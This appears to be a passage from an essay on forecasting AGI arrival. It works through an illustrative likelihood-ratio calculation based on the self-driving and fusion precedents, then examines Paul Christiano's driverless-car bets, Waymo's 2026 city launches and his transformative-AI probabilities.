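Self-driving cars and fusion power both had three of the five features. The fourth, a predictable response to more input, distinguishes AI from self-driving cars but not from fusion. Neither precedent fully had the fifth, early revenue. AI has two of the five features only in part.

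### An illustrative calculation

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much these marks could matter. They are not an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that AGI arrives by a date that one of its builders has announced, which is odds of 1:9. Each feature then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the feature is among technologies that arrived on time than among late ones. Assume that 75% of on-time technologies have any given feature. To estimate how common it is among late ones, count how many of the two precedents had it, call that number *k*, and take

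(k + 1)/(2 + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from a rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. Without them, a forecaster who had seen two late technologies without a feature would have to conclude that no late technology ever has it. The rule gives these ratios:

- If neither precedent had the feature, its frequency among late technologies is 25%, and the likelihood ratio is 75/25 = 3.
- If one of them had it, the frequency is 50% and the ratio is 1.5.
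- If both had it, the frequency is 75% and the ratio is 1, so the feature makes no difference.

If "partly present" counts as absent for self-driving's revenue, the table gives early revenue a ratio of 3, progress with compute 1.5, and the other three features 1. Multiplying by these ratios moves the odds from 1:9 to 4.5:9, a probability of 33%. Treating all five features as new to AI would multiply the odds by 3 five times, or by 243, giving 27:1, or 96%, which is much higher than the table supports.

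Even that figure depends on how generously the forecaster reads the table. If she counts driver assistance as early revenue, the ratio for revenue drops to 1.5 and the answer drops to 20%. If instead more compute doesn't lead all the way to AGI, AI lacks the third feature. A quarter of on-time technologies and half of late ones lack that feature, so its ratio is 0.5 instead of 1.5. With the revenue ratio back at 3, the answer is 14%.

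#### Features that come together

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the features occur independently, both among on-time technologies and among late ones. Revenue and compute don't, because a company with customers can buy more chips. If every technology with early revenue also made predictable progress from its inputs, knowing about the progress would add no information. The combined ratio would be 3, which gives 25%. The enthusiast's error could be much larger. If all five features were aspects of a single cycle, he should have multiplied by 3 only once, and his forecast should have been 25% instead of 96%.

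Dependence can also raise the estimate. Defenders of early dates think the features matter because they reinforce each other, so a technology that has both may rarely be late. Suppose only 5% of late technologies combine early revenue with predictable progress, instead of the 12.5% that independence implies, while the share among on-time technologies stays at 56%. The ratio for the pair is then about 11, which puts the probability of arriving on time at 56%. Nobody has the data to tell which assumption is closer to the truth, since no late technology in the table combines the two features.

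#### Where the starting odds come from

Laplace's rule can also supply the starting probability, but the result depends on whose predictions the forecaster counts. Brooks lists 18 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars. None had come true by his count, which gives (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 5%. One of the five settled predictions about AI on AI Forecast Ledger's list had come true, which gives (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%.

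| Starting probability | Revenue only (×3) | Revenue and compute (×4.5) | All five treated as new (×243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, from self-driving executives | 14% | 19% | 93% |
| 10%, as above | 25% | 33% | 96% |
| 29%, from prominent AI predictions | 55% | 64% | 99% |

Choosing one short list over the other changes the answer from 19% to 64%, a bigger change than the surviving differences make from any of these starting points. Both lists consist of hand-picked claims. The last row also counts some evidence twice. The success rate of AI predictions already reflects whatever advantages AI has, so a forecaster who starts from that rate shouldn't multiply by those advantages again.

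Surveys don't provide a firm starting point either. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys a year apart. Rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

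#### Why two precedents can't settle it

Two cases are very weak evidence of how common a feature is. If all frequencies seemed equally likely beforehand, then after seeing two late technologies without early revenue, a forecaster can be 95% sure only that between 1% and 71% of late technologies have it. The ratio for revenue could therefore be anywhere from about 1.1 to about 90, so revenue alone could raise a 10% forecast to anywhere from 11% to 91%.

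Dictation software could count as a third late technology with early revenue, since companies sold it from around 1990, long before computers could follow ordinary conversation reliably. Adding this one precedent would lower the ratio from 3 to about 1.9.

The 75% is the weakest number because the table includes no technology that arrived on time. At least two famous projects met their deadlines. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did it in 1969. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a target of 2005 and finished in 2003. Neither project funded itself by selling partial results. If the forecaster applies Laplace's rule to these two, early revenue comes out as common among on-time technologies as among late ones, so its ratio becomes 1 and the 33% falls to 14%.

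Governments gave both projects enough money until they finished. That suggests AI's real advantage over fusion is steady funding, whoever provides it. If so, self-driving had the same advantage, at least at Google, and the ratio is 1.5 at most.

The 75% also doesn't show whether a feature is related to delay, which was condition (a) of the two-part test. If a feature has no effect on timing, on-time technologies should have it just as often as late ones, and its ratio is 1 even if neither precedent had it.

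A forecaster could have done the same calculation for self-driving in 2016, with fusion as the only precedent. Suppose he counted driver assistance as early revenue and fleet data as the input that progress would follow. Revenue, which fusion lacked, would have a ratio of 2.25, and each of the other four features would have a ratio of 1.125. Together they would have raised a starting probability of 10% to 29%. The carmakers missed their dates, but an event with a 29% probability usually doesn't happen, so the miss doesn't show that his forecast was wrong.

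### Christiano's bet

Paul Christiano made about a dozen even-odds bets on driverless rides in ten US cities by July 2023. His forecasts can be tested because he gave probabilities at the time: 60% in April 2016, 50–60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018.

After losing, he thought that 30–40% would have been a better forecast given the evidence he had in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. We can't tell from the outcome whether he is right. He would lose 40% of the time if the true chance was 60% and 90% of the time if it was 10%, so his loss favours 10% over 60% by a ratio of only 2.25. Counting all dozen bets adds little evidence, because they all depended on nearly the same event.

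When a reader asked about the next five years, Christiano gave a new forecast. His median was about two and a half years, or around the end of January 2026, until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. If the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, his median was three and a half years. He had raised these figures from two years and two and a half years within a minute of posting them, and he told readers to judge their stability by that.

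The easier condition came true in 2026, on a date that depends on what counts:

- On 24 February, Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) puts its total at ten metropolitan areas. That satisfies the original wording, ten US cities, two years and seven months after the deadline.
- TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026) lists the other six as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest cities by population, which leaves nine, unless San Jose counts separately from San Francisco.
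- The tenth was Nashville, where Waymo began carrying the public on 7 April, according to Panzer (2026), in *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*.
- At first Waymo admitted only people it had invited in the new cities. It opened Nashville to everyone on 25 June and Houston on 20 August. If "a member of the public" means anyone with the app, the tenth city came no earlier than 20 August.

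These dates cover only Waymo's services. In February, the Associated Press's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026) described Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as still testing in only a few cities.

Nashville came about ten weeks after Christiano's median, and even the strictest date is less than seven months after it. Part of this accuracy was luck. If he had been 80% sure that the wait would last between 15 months and five years, and that was exactly the right amount of confidence, the event would still fall within ten weeks of his median only about one time in eight. He also had an easier question in 2023 than in 2016, because Waymo already had a driverless service in Phoenix and he was mostly predicting how fast a working system would spread. AGI forecasters are in his 2016 position, with no working system to watch yet.

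#### From cars to transformative AI

In the month he lost the bets, Christiano gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, about the probability he wished he had given for self-driving cars. But he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about self-driving and an hour or two forecasting it, compared with thousands of hours thinking about transformative AI and hundreds forecasting it. One reader objected that extra hours don't help if the forecaster's model is wrong.

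His change of mind about self-driving cars gives a rough measure of how far that experience should lower a forecast. In hindsight, he lowered his probability from 60% (odds of 1.5) to 30–40% (odds of 0.43 to 0.67), which divided his odds by between 2.25 and 3.5. The same correction would lower his 30% for transformative AI to 11–16%. But he said he had already tempered that forecast after seeing things take surprisingly long, so applying the correction would count the lesson twice.

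The correction is about as large as the upward adjustment for AI in the illustrative calculation, where the remaining differences multiplied the odds by between 2.25 and 4.5. A forecaster who lowers her AGI estimate because self-driving cars were late, then raises it because AI has revenue and scaling laws, may end up roughly where she started.

Christiano gave other figures in October 2023, when Dwarkesh Patel asked him about AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. He said 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, though he said he hadn't revisited the numbers for months. A straight line between them gives a little over 20% by mid-2033. That is lower than 30%, but the lower figure may not reflect a change of mind, because building a Dyson sphere is a much harder test than matching the economic impact of cheap simulated experts.

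The passing of time should also have changed his forecast. If the risk was the same in each of the ten years behind his 30%, the absence of transformative AI by late 2026 would by itself reduce the chance of its arriving by July 2033 to about 21%. If he had expected it only near the end of the period, the chance would hardly fall.

To bring 21% back up to 30%, he would need evidence 1.6 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2033 as if it isn't. Panels of forecasters have underestimated AI on most of the measures they were asked about, and that could easily be strong enough evidence. It would be weaker if we should expect the same fast progress on tests even when AI is still missing something important, such as long-term memory.
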